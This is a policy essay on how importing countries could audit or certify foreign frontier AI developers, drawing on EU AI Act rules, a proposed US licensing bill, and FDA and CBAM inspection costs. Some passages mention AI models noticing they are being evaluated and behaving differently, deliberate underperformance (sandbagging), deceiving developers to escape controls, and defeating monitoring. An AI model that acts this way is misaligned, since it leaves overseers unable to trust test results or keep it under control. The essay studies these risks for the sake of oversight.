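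Developers will be reluctant to show their defences to anyone, and more so to inspectors working for another government. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from mergers, where a small team sees confidential documents in a controlled room and doesn't share them with the people negotiating the deal. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, on computers the developer monitors. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried out specialised hardware that lets an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

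A good result means that competent people looked for weaknesses and found none they thought serious. It doesn't establish that a foreign intelligence service would fail. The result might hold for six months or a year if nothing important changes, but moving the weights to a new data centre could invalidate it. For a company that publishes its weights, security matters mainly before publication and for models whose weights it keeps private.

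### Rules, decisions and past incidents

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities they would consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if a model has them. To check whether a developer follows its framework, auditors need release checklists, records of who approved what, and interviews with staff who can explain how decisions are made in practice.

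According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors with that access could repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. This evidence would be valuable, but it would show only that the company obeyed its own rules. A developer with lax rules could pass more easily than one with demanding rules, so the importing country would need its own standard to certify both.

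Auditors would also want to know about any undisclosed models. One method is compute accounting, which compares the amount of computing a company's chips could have done against the training and other uses the company has declared. An unexplained gap could mean a hidden model or poor record-keeping. This is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take most claims about computing on trust in less intensive audits.

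Laws define incidents differently, so a developer's incident record is harder to check than it sounds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a draft American federal law with existing state laws. Under the draft, an event can count as a critical safety incident even if it harmed no one. Unlike the state laws, the draft doesn't cover cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The same company could therefore have a different number of incidents under each law. The precedent from cyber security is discouraging. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports.

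Even with one definition of an incident, a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Auditors would probably learn more by choosing a few incidents and tracing what the company did next than by counting them all. Brundage and colleagues think a thorough review once or twice a year would be enough, because rules and management habits change slowly, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

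### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance combine these checks and make explicit what each audit leaves uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
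| 2. Moderate | Months | Models without safeguards, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years | Every model and its weights, authority to examine any process | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

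They recommend the limited level for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, the moderate level for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected moderate audits to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought the high level might follow in early 2027 and the very high level late that year, given heavy investment. The price rises steeply with the level.

At the limited level, for example, auditors with API access for three weeks might report that they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An importing country would be taking a risk if it concluded from this that the developer is safe in general, because the auditors saw only one system for a short time and relied on the company for most of what they knew about it.

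In the invented example of four developers, *f* was the chance that a test passes a careless company. These levels suggest that *f* depends a lot on how the company is careless. A moderate audit should catch a company that skips its own procedures, reports only its best results or neglects basic security. A company that tries to deceive its auditors is much more likely to pass. There appears to be no published estimate of either chance for AI audits, so the 20 per cent in the example can't yet be replaced with a measured figure.

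Brundage and colleagues connect the very high level with arms control and think it might be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. An importing country that distrusts a developer's government, and suspects that government of helping the developer hide things, would want something similar. Developer certification is supposed to be most useful in these cases, because a regime finding isn't available, but they need a kind of audit that doesn't exist yet.

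If companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want payment not to depend on the result now, and at the high level they want it to come from someone other than the company. An importing country could appoint the auditors itself, although a foreign developer might then suspect them of working for its competitors.

If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. That rule works only if the developer is free to grant access. It may not be, for example, when export controls prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information.

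### Why a passed test may not describe normal use

Every test is a sample of a model's behaviour, so the result depends partly on chance. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate probably lies between 0.3 and 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts would produce no success about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the testers might have reported that K3 couldn't complete the attack.

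Larger samples make testing more reliable, but they can still miss rare failures. Suppose testers make 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them. They can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1 in 100 similar requests. A service that received 10,000 such requests a day could still answer up to about 100 of them. Attackers also keep trying variations until something works and then share it, instead of choosing requests at random.

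A more troubling possibility is that a model behaves differently during a test. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial or was probably an evaluation. If a model behaves well for that reason, testers learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use, and more samples won't help, because every sample has the same flaw. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

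In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road, which suggests that certifiers should examine AI systems in real use as well as in a test environment. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. An AI model might learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

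Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, reading the model's written reasoning or examining its internal calculations. These methods may become less effective. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. If that happens, auditors could become more likely to wrongly pass a careless developer, even as they gain experience.

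Companies also change after the assessors leave. Brundage and colleagues propose a "live" certificate that specifies the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A material change in any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Auditors could record a statistical signature of the model's outputs and later check whether customers are getting the same model. An importing country could do much of this without the company's help.

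It is less clear what should count as a material change. If every update triggers a review, a company that adjusts its model weekly will never hold a valid certificate for long. If only large changes count, someone has to define "large", and the field has no agreed measure comparable to accountants' financial thresholds. Outside checks of a public model can't reveal changes to the company's internal models, so the certificate depends on the company to report those changes.

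### The European Union supervises developers one by one

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a working system for judging foreign developers individually. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model, one capable of a wide range of tasks, on the EU market. A developer based in a country with weak AI oversight has the same duties as one based in the EU.

Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts such a model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations.

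An appointed representative gives regulators somebody to contact, which Italy lacked when DeepSeek's companies told it that they didn't operate there. This doesn't solve the whole problem, because a company that denies doing business in Europe can decline to appoint one. The authorities then have to rely on app stores and network blocks again.

The documents have to describe how the developer trained and tested the model, and the AI Office can ask to see them. The developer must also give technical information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to appoint a representative or prepare most of the technical documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

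The duties for models with systemic risk closely match what an assessor would want to check. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will.

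A threshold like this can miss models that worry an importing country. DeepSeek R1, the model behind the 94 per cent jailbreak result, is probably below it. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, but it has to justify doing so.

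Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer of a model with systemic risk writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on the model. The developer also has qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. If someone steals the weights, the developer has five days to make an initial report.

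Signing the code is voluntary. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way, so the AI Office gets the most orderly evidence from companies that were already willing to provide it.

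The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can now demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, using an API or the source code. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how well these powers work on a company with no staff or property in Europe.

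None of this amounts to a certificate. The AI Office doesn't approve a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, and a developer that meets its obligations gets no official finding that it is safe. All four developers in the invented example could enter the EU market on the same day, and the AI Office would then have to discover that B and D were careless. This avoids false rejections but leaves false acceptances in place until someone notices them. That is reasonable for a hosted service, which the developer can correct or switch off, but for downloadable weights a recall order comes too late.

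### Approval before release in the United States

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the act as a full licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Department of Commerce would establish the evaluations and could block a dangerous model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing.

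It is unclear whether a foreign developer would need this approval. Hashim and colleagues compare the bill with two others before Congress but do not address this question. The answer depends largely on how the law defines who must apply. If it covers only companies based in the United States, it is a domestic licence, and Kimi K3 could reach American users without one. If it covers anyone who offers a model to people in the United States, approval becomes a condition of market access and an example of developer certification. Open weights would still be hard to regulate, because the regulator would have to act against the American websites and cloud companies that host them.

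The bill's use of independent verifiers would at least suit foreign developers better than the main alternative. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three proposals, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. China seems very unlikely to let American officials work inside DeepSeek. It might accept a private auditor that both sides trusted, although the auditor would need deep access too.

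Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration already does. In July 2026 the White House was close to completing a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether participation was voluntary were uncertain. By mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A certification scheme meant to change how foreign developers behave would have to publish its criteria, because companies can't prepare for criteria they can't read.

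Approval before release also requires enough staff to evaluate the models. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a different proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. That requirement would work only if CAISI could keep up. If a law made developers wait for an answer, the same staff shortage would delay safe models. Foreign developers might wait longest, since verifiers would have to work across languages and legal systems and might know less about the company at the start.

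An authority may have little time to audit a model before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI needed a week to produce preliminary results on cyber attacks alone, and even a limited audit typically takes several weeks. To finish in time, an authority would have had to start before the release or persuade Moonshot to postpone publication. Moonshot would have had little reason to agree unless it wanted customers in that authority's market.

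## What it costs to verify abroad

An authority that certifies foreign developers has to find qualified assessors, pay them and get them into companies overseas. Judging a foreign regulator takes some of the same work. No AI authority has done either for long enough to show what it costs, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done both for medicines. Its investigators visit foreign factories that supply the American market. It also relies on visits by regulators in other countries under mutual recognition, an agreement by which regulators accept each other's inspections or approvals.

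### How the FDA chooses which factories to visit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three main types of FDA inspection in *Drug Safety* (2024). In a preapproval inspection, the FDA checks that the data in a new drug's application are genuine and that the factory can make the drug properly. A surveillance inspection is a routine visit to a factory whose drugs are already on sale. A for-cause inspection follows a complaint, a report of a defect or earlier enforcement action. The equivalents in AI would be a check before a model's release, a regular audit of the company and an investigation after an incident.

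The FDA makes preapproval and for-cause visits largely in response to new applications and complaints. It has more factories than it can visit for surveillance, so it ranks them by risk, considering how dangerous a badly made product would be, the factory's recall history, and when and how often the FDA has inspected it before. In fiscal 2019 the agency had about 4,200 drug factories in its catalogue and carried out about 1,700 inspections. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, promised that "at some point, we will come", but admitted that the agency had not managed to visit plants every two years.

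An authority with five or ten frontier developers to check could visit every one each year, so it wouldn't need to rank them. It would still have to decide which models and which parts of each company to examine.

### What the FDA did in fiscal 2025

The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 4,816 foreign drug sites and 15,850 foreign medical device sites registered for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The agency carried out 992 surveillance and for-cause inspections abroad, 897 of them routine, and 2,740 surveillance and for-cause inspections in the United States. It also recognised 393 inspections by foreign regulators.

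| Region | Registered drug and device sites | FDA inspections | Foreign regulators' inspections recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,553 | 218 | 0 |
| European Union | 4,830 | 227 | 368 |
| India | 1,417 | 217 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 793 | 51 | 25 |
| Other foreign countries | 7,073 | 279 | 0 |
| All foreign | 20,666 | 992 | 393 |

The FDA's total of 992 foreign inspections and its register of 20,666 foreign sites are not directly comparable, so dividing one by the other, which gives about 5 per cent, does not show the share of foreign sites inspected each year. The register includes makers of the lowest-risk devices, whose inspections the agency leaves out of the total, and device companies that cancelled their registration during the year. The inspection total also omits preapproval inspections, of which the FDA carried out 103 abroad.

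The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives a better idea of coverage because it counts only human drug factories that the agency has confirmed supply the American market. In fiscal 2025 there were 2,578 such factories abroad, and the FDA carried out 546 surveillance and for-cause inspections abroad, or about one for every five factories. The rate in the United States was almost the same, although half of the American sites make only medical gases.

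The FDA spent about $77.2 million of its public funding on foreign drug and device inspections in fiscal 2025, and $143.6 million on domestic ones. That is roughly $78,000 per foreign inspection and $52,000 per domestic one. Both figures are too low because they leave out the fees that companies pay towards inspections and the cost of any enforcement. The ratio may be more reliable. A foreign inspection cost about 50% more than a domestic one, and the previous year's figures, in the FDA's *Inspections of Establishments*, give nearly the same ratio.

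### Keeping people who can do the work

The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, down from 1,671 in fiscal 2019, and its officials attributed the drop partly to a shortage of investigators. GAO found that vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Seven of the nine posts in the China office were empty, as were four of the seven in India. In the main pool of about 230 investigators, who are based in the United States and do most of the foreign work, the agency hired 105 people in less than three years but lost the same number.

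Most of those who left the pool took other jobs at the FDA, often for the same pay. Officials thought travel was the biggest reason. Investigators can spend up to three-quarters of their time away from home, and one spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. People also left because of pay, training, workload and family life. GAO last updated its recommendation on the problem after a March 2026 letter from the FDA, and the agency had still not given it a complete plan for dealing with travel and workload.

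New recruits could not quickly replace the people who left, because an investigator typically needs two or three years of experience before inspecting a foreign factory alone. In June 2024, 36 per cent of the main pool had not reached that point. Experienced investigators also did fewer inspections because they were training the new ones.

AI testers would travel less, since they would have to visit a developer only to check its security or interview its staff. But they might be harder to retain, because the companies they inspect would want to hire them. An authority with 20 specialists and the FDA's annual turnover of 22 per cent would lose four or five a year, and each might be the only person who knew a particular developer well. Turnover would also be a problem for certifying whole regimes, since somebody who can't audit a developer will struggle to judge whether a foreign regulator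 does it well.

### The cost of arriving without warning

For years the FDA usually arrived unannounced at American factories but warned foreign ones, often eight weeks or more in advance. Its investigators also relied on the foreign companies for translators. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) questioned whether such inspections were equivalent to domestic ones. The FDA designed a trial of independent interpreters in China, but in July 2025 it told GAO that the trial could not start without more resources.

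The FDA had more success with unannounced visits. It began a trial in India in March 2022 and later extended it to China, giving factories at most 72 hours' notice. These visits need more staff because the FDA decided to send two investigators, for safety, instead of the usual one. On two early visits in India, the investigators found another country's regulator already there. At another factory, they found that the company had gone out of business.

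In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, complained of a "double standard" that favoured foreign companies. The announcement, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), stated that the agency found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance warning of inspections. Lachman Consultants (2026) quote FDA figures showing that the unannounced share of inspections by the agency's India office rose from 47 per cent in fiscal 2025 to 87 per cent in the part of fiscal 2026 covered by the data. In China the share rose from 19 to 61 per cent.

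The claim about deficiencies seems at odds with the agency's own data on human drugs. In fiscal 2025, 8 per cent of inspections in China led to the most serious classification, compared with 21.6 per cent in the United States. The announcement also covered food and devices, which could explain some of the mismatch, and the results depend on which factories the FDA chose to visit. Chinese factories may also have done well because most knew the investigators were coming. If so, their results should get worse now that most visits are unannounced.

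An AI authority can test a developer's public model very cheaply and without notice by opening an ordinary customer account under another name. Checking internal models or the security of the weights requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer will usually know when the assessors are coming.

### What mutual recognition saves

Each inspection by a foreign regulator that the FDA accepts may save it a visit. If all 393 inspections it recognised in fiscal 2025 had replaced FDA visits at the average cost, the agency would have saved about $31 million. The true saving was probably smaller, since the FDA might not have visited all of those factories that year, and Europe is easier to reach than India or China. The estimate also depends on which inspections are counted. The FDA's report on human drugs includes only 61 inspections by partners. The total of 393 also covers animal drugs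 and some biological products, which may explain part of the gap.

None of the 393 inspections took place in China or India, although GAO found that nearly 40 per cent of the foreign factories making drugs for Americans are in those two countries. The FDA has mutual recognition agreements with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but not with China or India. It can also use European regulators' reports on factories in other countries. It did so about 30 times in fiscal 2021, when the pandemic kept its own staff at home, but fewer than five times in fiscal 2023, because European inspectors were also travelling less.

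So mutual recognition saves the FDA the most work in places where it was already least worried, and, as intended, frees investigators for places where it worries more. But with fewer trips to Europe, a larger share of the staff's travel is to India and China, and officials told GAO that this had made the job harder.

Partner reports also have limits. An inspection may have covered the wrong part of a factory. Europe regulates sunscreen and some other products as cosmetics, while the United States regulates them as drugs, so European drug inspectors may never have looked at them. The FDA has to judge each report separately if it comes from a regulator without a mutual recognition agreement, and one such report was three pages long and too vague to use. Before AI regulators could rely on each other's audit reports, they would have to agree on what a report should contain and which models count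 as frontier models.

### How the FDA decides that a regulator is capable

The FDA's *Framework for Mutual Recognition Agreements and Arrangements Relating to Drugs* (2023) lists what staff should look for in a foreign regulator. The regulator must have legal authority to inspect factories against a suitable standard, adequately monitor the factories in its territory, have enough resources and use them, and employ trained inspectors. It must also be able to act against bad drugs and write reports detailed enough for the FDA to base decisions on. The FDA also examines the regulator's rules on conflicts of interest. The regulator's procedures don't have to be identical to the FDA's.

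For the European Union, FDA staff began by watching the EU audit its members' regulators. They accompanied the auditors to drug factories to watch the national inspectors at work. The audits used 78 indicators, mostly from an international scheme for drug inspectors. The FDA then assessed each regulator itself, using its legislation, training records, written procedures and a sample of its inspection reports. One team made a recommendation, a second team reviewed it, and the agency's leaders had to approve the result.

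According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented the part on drug factories. The EU invited the FDA to observe its audits in September 2014, and the FDA finished assessing EU countries' human drug regulators in July 2019, almost five years later. It assessed each country separately because national authorities have some discretion in how they apply their shared EU law. The EU also assessed the FDA. The FDA must reassess each regulator at least every five years, can suspend its recognition, and can still inspect any factory itself.

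This is more thorough than a review of laws and staffing, because the assessors watch inspectors work and read their reports. An AI authority could similarly observe a foreign regulator auditing a developer. But drug regulators took almost five years to assess one group of friendly countries, even with decades of shared manufacturing standards to work from. Frontier models would change many times in that period.

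The drug agreements are also narrower than a regime finding for AI would be. They let the FDA rely on another regulator's report on a particular factory, but they don't admit every drug made in, for example, Germany, and a new drug still needs the FDA's own approval.

### When relying on a regime becomes cheaper

Whether it is cheaper to judge the regime depends on how many developers it oversees. Suppose a country has *n* developers and the importing authority spends *c* a year checking each one. Direct checking then costs

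*nc*

If the authority relies on the regime instead, it pays *A* a year to assess the foreign regulator and keep that assessment up to date. It also repeats a share *s* of the direct checks, to see whether the regulator is missing anything. The total is

*A* + *snc*

The two designs cost the same when *nc* = *A* + *snc*. Moving the checks to one side gives *nc*(1 − *s*) = *A*, so the break-even number of developers is

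*n* = *A* / (*c*(1 − *s*))

In a hypothetical example, a year of checks on one developer costs 1 unit, assessing the regulator costs 4, and the authority repeats a fifth of the checks. Relying on the regulator then saves 0.8 units per developer, so the break-even number is 4 / 0.8 = 5 developers.

| Developers in the country | Direct checks | Relying on the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
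| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14 |

Which approach costs less depends on how many developers each exporting country has, since the authority has to pay *A* again for every new regime. Most countries have no frontier developer, and many of the others have one or two. With these values, assessing the regulator of a country with one developer would cost the authority more than four times as much as checking the developer. In the drug industry, the FDA has thousands of European sites on its register, so even an expensive assessment costs little per site.

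Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so it would be at or above the break-even number. China might be as well, but many authorities would not trust a Chinese regulator enough to repeat only a fifth of the checks. If they repeated four-fifths, the break-even number would rise to 20, so distrust can cancel the saving in one of the few countries with enough developers to produce it.

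The FDA's experience suggests that a fifth may be optimistic, even between allies. Its fiscal 2025 data on human drugs include 103 inspections in Europe. If all 61 partner inspections took place there, the FDA still did 42 itself, or about 41 per cent. Some of those 42 may have had a purpose other than checking on the partner, such as following up a complaint. If *s* is 0.4, the break-even number in the example rises from 5 to nearly 7.

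The scope of the rules also determines *n*. A country has a handful of decisions to make if it certifies only frontier companies, but it may have thousands if it covers every foreign business that sells an AI service, and direct checks at this depth then become impossible. A country might sensibly audit frontier developers directly and rely on foreign regulators for the rest.

Splitting costs among the members of a club favours regime findings only if the members share assessments of regulators but each do their own audits of developers. If ten members divide both *A* and *c* equally, the break-even number doesn't change. Members could easily end up sharing only the assessments, because developers may refuse to let one country's auditors pass their secrets to nine others. The FDA needed new legal authority from Congress before it could share inspection reports containing trade secrets with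 foreign governments without the companies' written consent.

The formula also counts only what the importing authority spends, not what the home regulator spends on checking its own developers. If the home regulator would have done those checks anyway, relying on them avoids duplication. If the regulator exists mainly to win market access, the total cost may be higher than for direct checks, with most of it passed to another government.

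### What checks on AI cost now

Automated tests of AI are cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in model usage fees to run one agent through eight standard benchmarks, and about $46,000 for all 242 runs in its data set. Longer tasks cost more: in *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass through one software benchmark cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model, and testers usually want several passes.

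Automated safety tests can be just as cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026) put seven agents through about 1,000 simulated tasks each, at an estimated $50 to $500 per agent. The estimates look rough, since the paper's prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for the most expensive agent. Even so, an authority could afford to repeat tests like these whenever a developer changed its model.

Audits by people cost hundreds of times more. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for their limited level of assurance, $1 million or more for the moderate level, and several million dollars a year for the two highest. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. They suggest that automation might lower the price, but that auditors might then spend the savings on more computing power to look harder for problems.

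At $1 million each, moderate audits of ten foreign developers would cost $10 million a year, about an eighth of the public funds the FDA spent on foreign inspections in fiscal 2025. A large market could easily afford that. If audits at the highest levels cost, for illustration, $5 million each, auditing twenty developers would cost $100 million, which a rich country or a club could still afford. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason for such buyers to prefer regime findings, and a shortage of people able to do the audits is a better one. A small country acting alone, however, might find even $10 million hard to justify.

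There is no comparable estimate of *A* for AI. The drug agreements don't supply one either, because under the FDA's staff guide each office staffs and funds assessments from its own resources. In the example, a value of 4 means assessing a regulator costs as much as auditing four developers. That could be too low if the assessors have to watch several audits from start to finish.

### New models make both designs more expensive

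A drug factory may make the same product for years, while a frontier developer may release several models in one. It helps to divide *c* into a yearly audit of the company, *F*, and a cost *v* for checking each of *r* releases:

*c* = *F* + *rv*

Suppose the company audit costs 0.6 units, testing each release costs 0.1, and the developer releases four models a year. Then *c* is 1, as before. With twelve releases a year, *c* rises to 1.8 and the break-even number falls from 5 to about 2.8. Frequent releases therefore seem to favour relying on the home regulator, which is closer to the developer and can test each model once for every market.

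But a fast-changing industry also makes the assessment of the regulator go out of date sooner. Suppose a full assessment costs 15 units and monitoring costs 1 unit a year. Over the FDA's five-year cycle, that averages 4 units a year, the original value of *A*. If the authority repeats the assessment every two years, *A* rises to 8.5. With twelve releases a year, the break-even number is about 5.9, slightly above its original value. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly a good regulator can fall behind, which nobody has measured for AI.

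The cost of verifying each release, *v*, depends mostly on how much human work it takes. If the authority only reruns automated tests, *v* is a few thousand dollars and extra releases add little to the total. If experts have to spend weeks attacking the safeguards of each new model, verifying releases could soon cost more than the company audit.

The FDA doesn't always inspect a factory before approving a new drug. It may skip the inspection if the factory recently did well in one for a similar or more complex product. In fiscal 2025 it also used 69 partner inspections and 141 remote reviews of factory records to help decide on applications. An AI authority could likewise accept a minor update based on the last company audit. This would be riskier than for drugs, because a model that looks like a small update may have gained a dangerous ability, so the authority would want to run at least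 the automated tests first.

### Who should pay

The FDA pays for drug inspections with taxes and industry fees. Sweeney (2025), an FDA official, reported that generic drug companies' fees paid for 87 of the agency's 210 human and animal drug investigators. Charging AI developers fees too would be reasonable, since they profit from access to the market, and even several million dollars is small compared with what a leading developer spends on training. The authority should collect the fee and appoint the auditors itself.

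Fees could also protect inspections from budget cuts, if the law reserved the money for them. The FDA has fallen far short of its target of 19,200 foreign food inspections a year. *Today's Topic* (Flynn, 2026) puts the average from 2018 to 2023 at 917. Inspections then fell to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic, and current and former officials blamed staff cuts (Waldman and Roberts, 2025, *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*). The target may have been unrealistic. GAO has asked Congress to consider having the FDA work out how many inspections would be enough, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

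Deciding who should pay to assess a foreign regulator is harder. Charging the foreign government would make the assessors like auditors paid by the client they audit, and charging its developers would make them pay for someone else's assessment. The importing country will probably have to use public money, as the FDA does. But if developers pay for their own certificates, an authority short of funds will prefer to certify developers, even where a regime finding would cost less overall.

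## What happens to developers without a certificate

Audits cost money and few people can do them, so some developers will have no certificate when they want to sell. Some will be careless, while others will be careful companies that couldn't find an auditor or that sell too little in the market to justify the expense. The authority has to decide how to treat uncertified developers by default without knowing which are careful, and its choice affects how many developers apply.

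The European Union has faced the same problem with foreign factories. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emit while making goods for the EU. Factories inside the EU already pay for their emissions, and the EU wants to stop production from moving to countries where polluting is cheaper. Reporting began in October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since January 2026. CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Lawmakers have provisionally agreed that from 2028 it will also cover 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*).

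An importer can declare the verified emissions of the plant that made the goods. Otherwise it uses a default value, which the European Commission usually sets for each product and country of origin and then raises by a mark-up. The verified figure works like developer certification, although it covers one plant rather than a whole company. The default only partly resembles a finding about a national regime, because it reflects how much a country's factories emit on average rather than how well the government supervises them.

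### How a plant proves its emissions

The legal duty falls on the importer, who is within reach of EU authorities. A foreign steelmaker breaks no EU law by refusing to measure its emissions, but its steel may then cost more to import. An AI authority could copy this by putting the duty on app stores, cloud hosts or business customers. That would help with companies like those behind DeepSeek, which told Italian authorities they didn't operate in Italy.

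A steelmaker that wants to use its own figures starts with a monitoring plan, then measures the whole plant's emissions over a calendar year, assigns them to production processes and divides them among the tonnes of each product. If a plant makes the same product in two ways, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2547* (2025) requires a weighted average, so the plant can't report only its cleaner line. Emissions from making certain ingredients also count, and the plant can use verified figures for some of these and defaults for others. To keep commercially sensitive details private, it can give the importer only a summary of its report.

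An independent verifier then checks the report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) requires the verifier to visit the plant in person in the first year and at least every two years after that, with looser rules for some power stations. In between, the verifier can make a virtual visit or skip the visit if the risks are low and the plant hasn't had a significant change, such as a new production line or a different energy supply. A virtual visit is also enough if an extraordinary event outside the plant's control keeps the verifier away. If anything else keeps the verifier out, it can't verify the plant, and the importer has to use the default.

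The verifier has to reach reasonable assurance that the report contains no material misstatement. An error is material if it exceeds 5 per cent of the emissions per tonne of a product, but the verifier can also object to smaller errors that seem important. AI auditors have no agreed threshold like this.

Even with detailed rules and a familiar unit of measurement, the EU started charging before it had the people to do the checks. The Commission published its guidance for verifiers in late August 2026, almost eight months after the charge took effect. Germany's accreditation body did not approve TÜV SÜD, a large testing company, until 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). A week later CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, announced its approval from the Dutch accreditation body (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*,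 2026).

The delay has probably done limited harm so far because no importer has had to pay yet. According to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, importers can start paying for their 2026 imports on 1 February 2027 and have until 30 September to declare them. Verifiers therefore have most of a year to work through the first reports. But exporters need to know sooner what their goods will cost, and Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* warned Asian stainless steel makers about a verification bottleneck in July 2026.

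### Why the default is higher than the average

If the default were a country's average, every plant dirtier than average would choose it and pay too little. The Commission therefore adds a mark-up. It didn't have good enough data on how much foreign plants differ, so it used the differences among EU plants instead. The mark-up is generally 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028, with a lower rate for fertilisers. One official reason for raising the mark-up gradually, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), is the small number of verifiers.

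If the Commission has no value for a country or product, the importer uses a table for "other countries and territories". Under a stricter rule, a plant that can't identify the country that produced one of its ingredients must use the value of the country with the highest emissions, so it gains nothing by claiming not to know.

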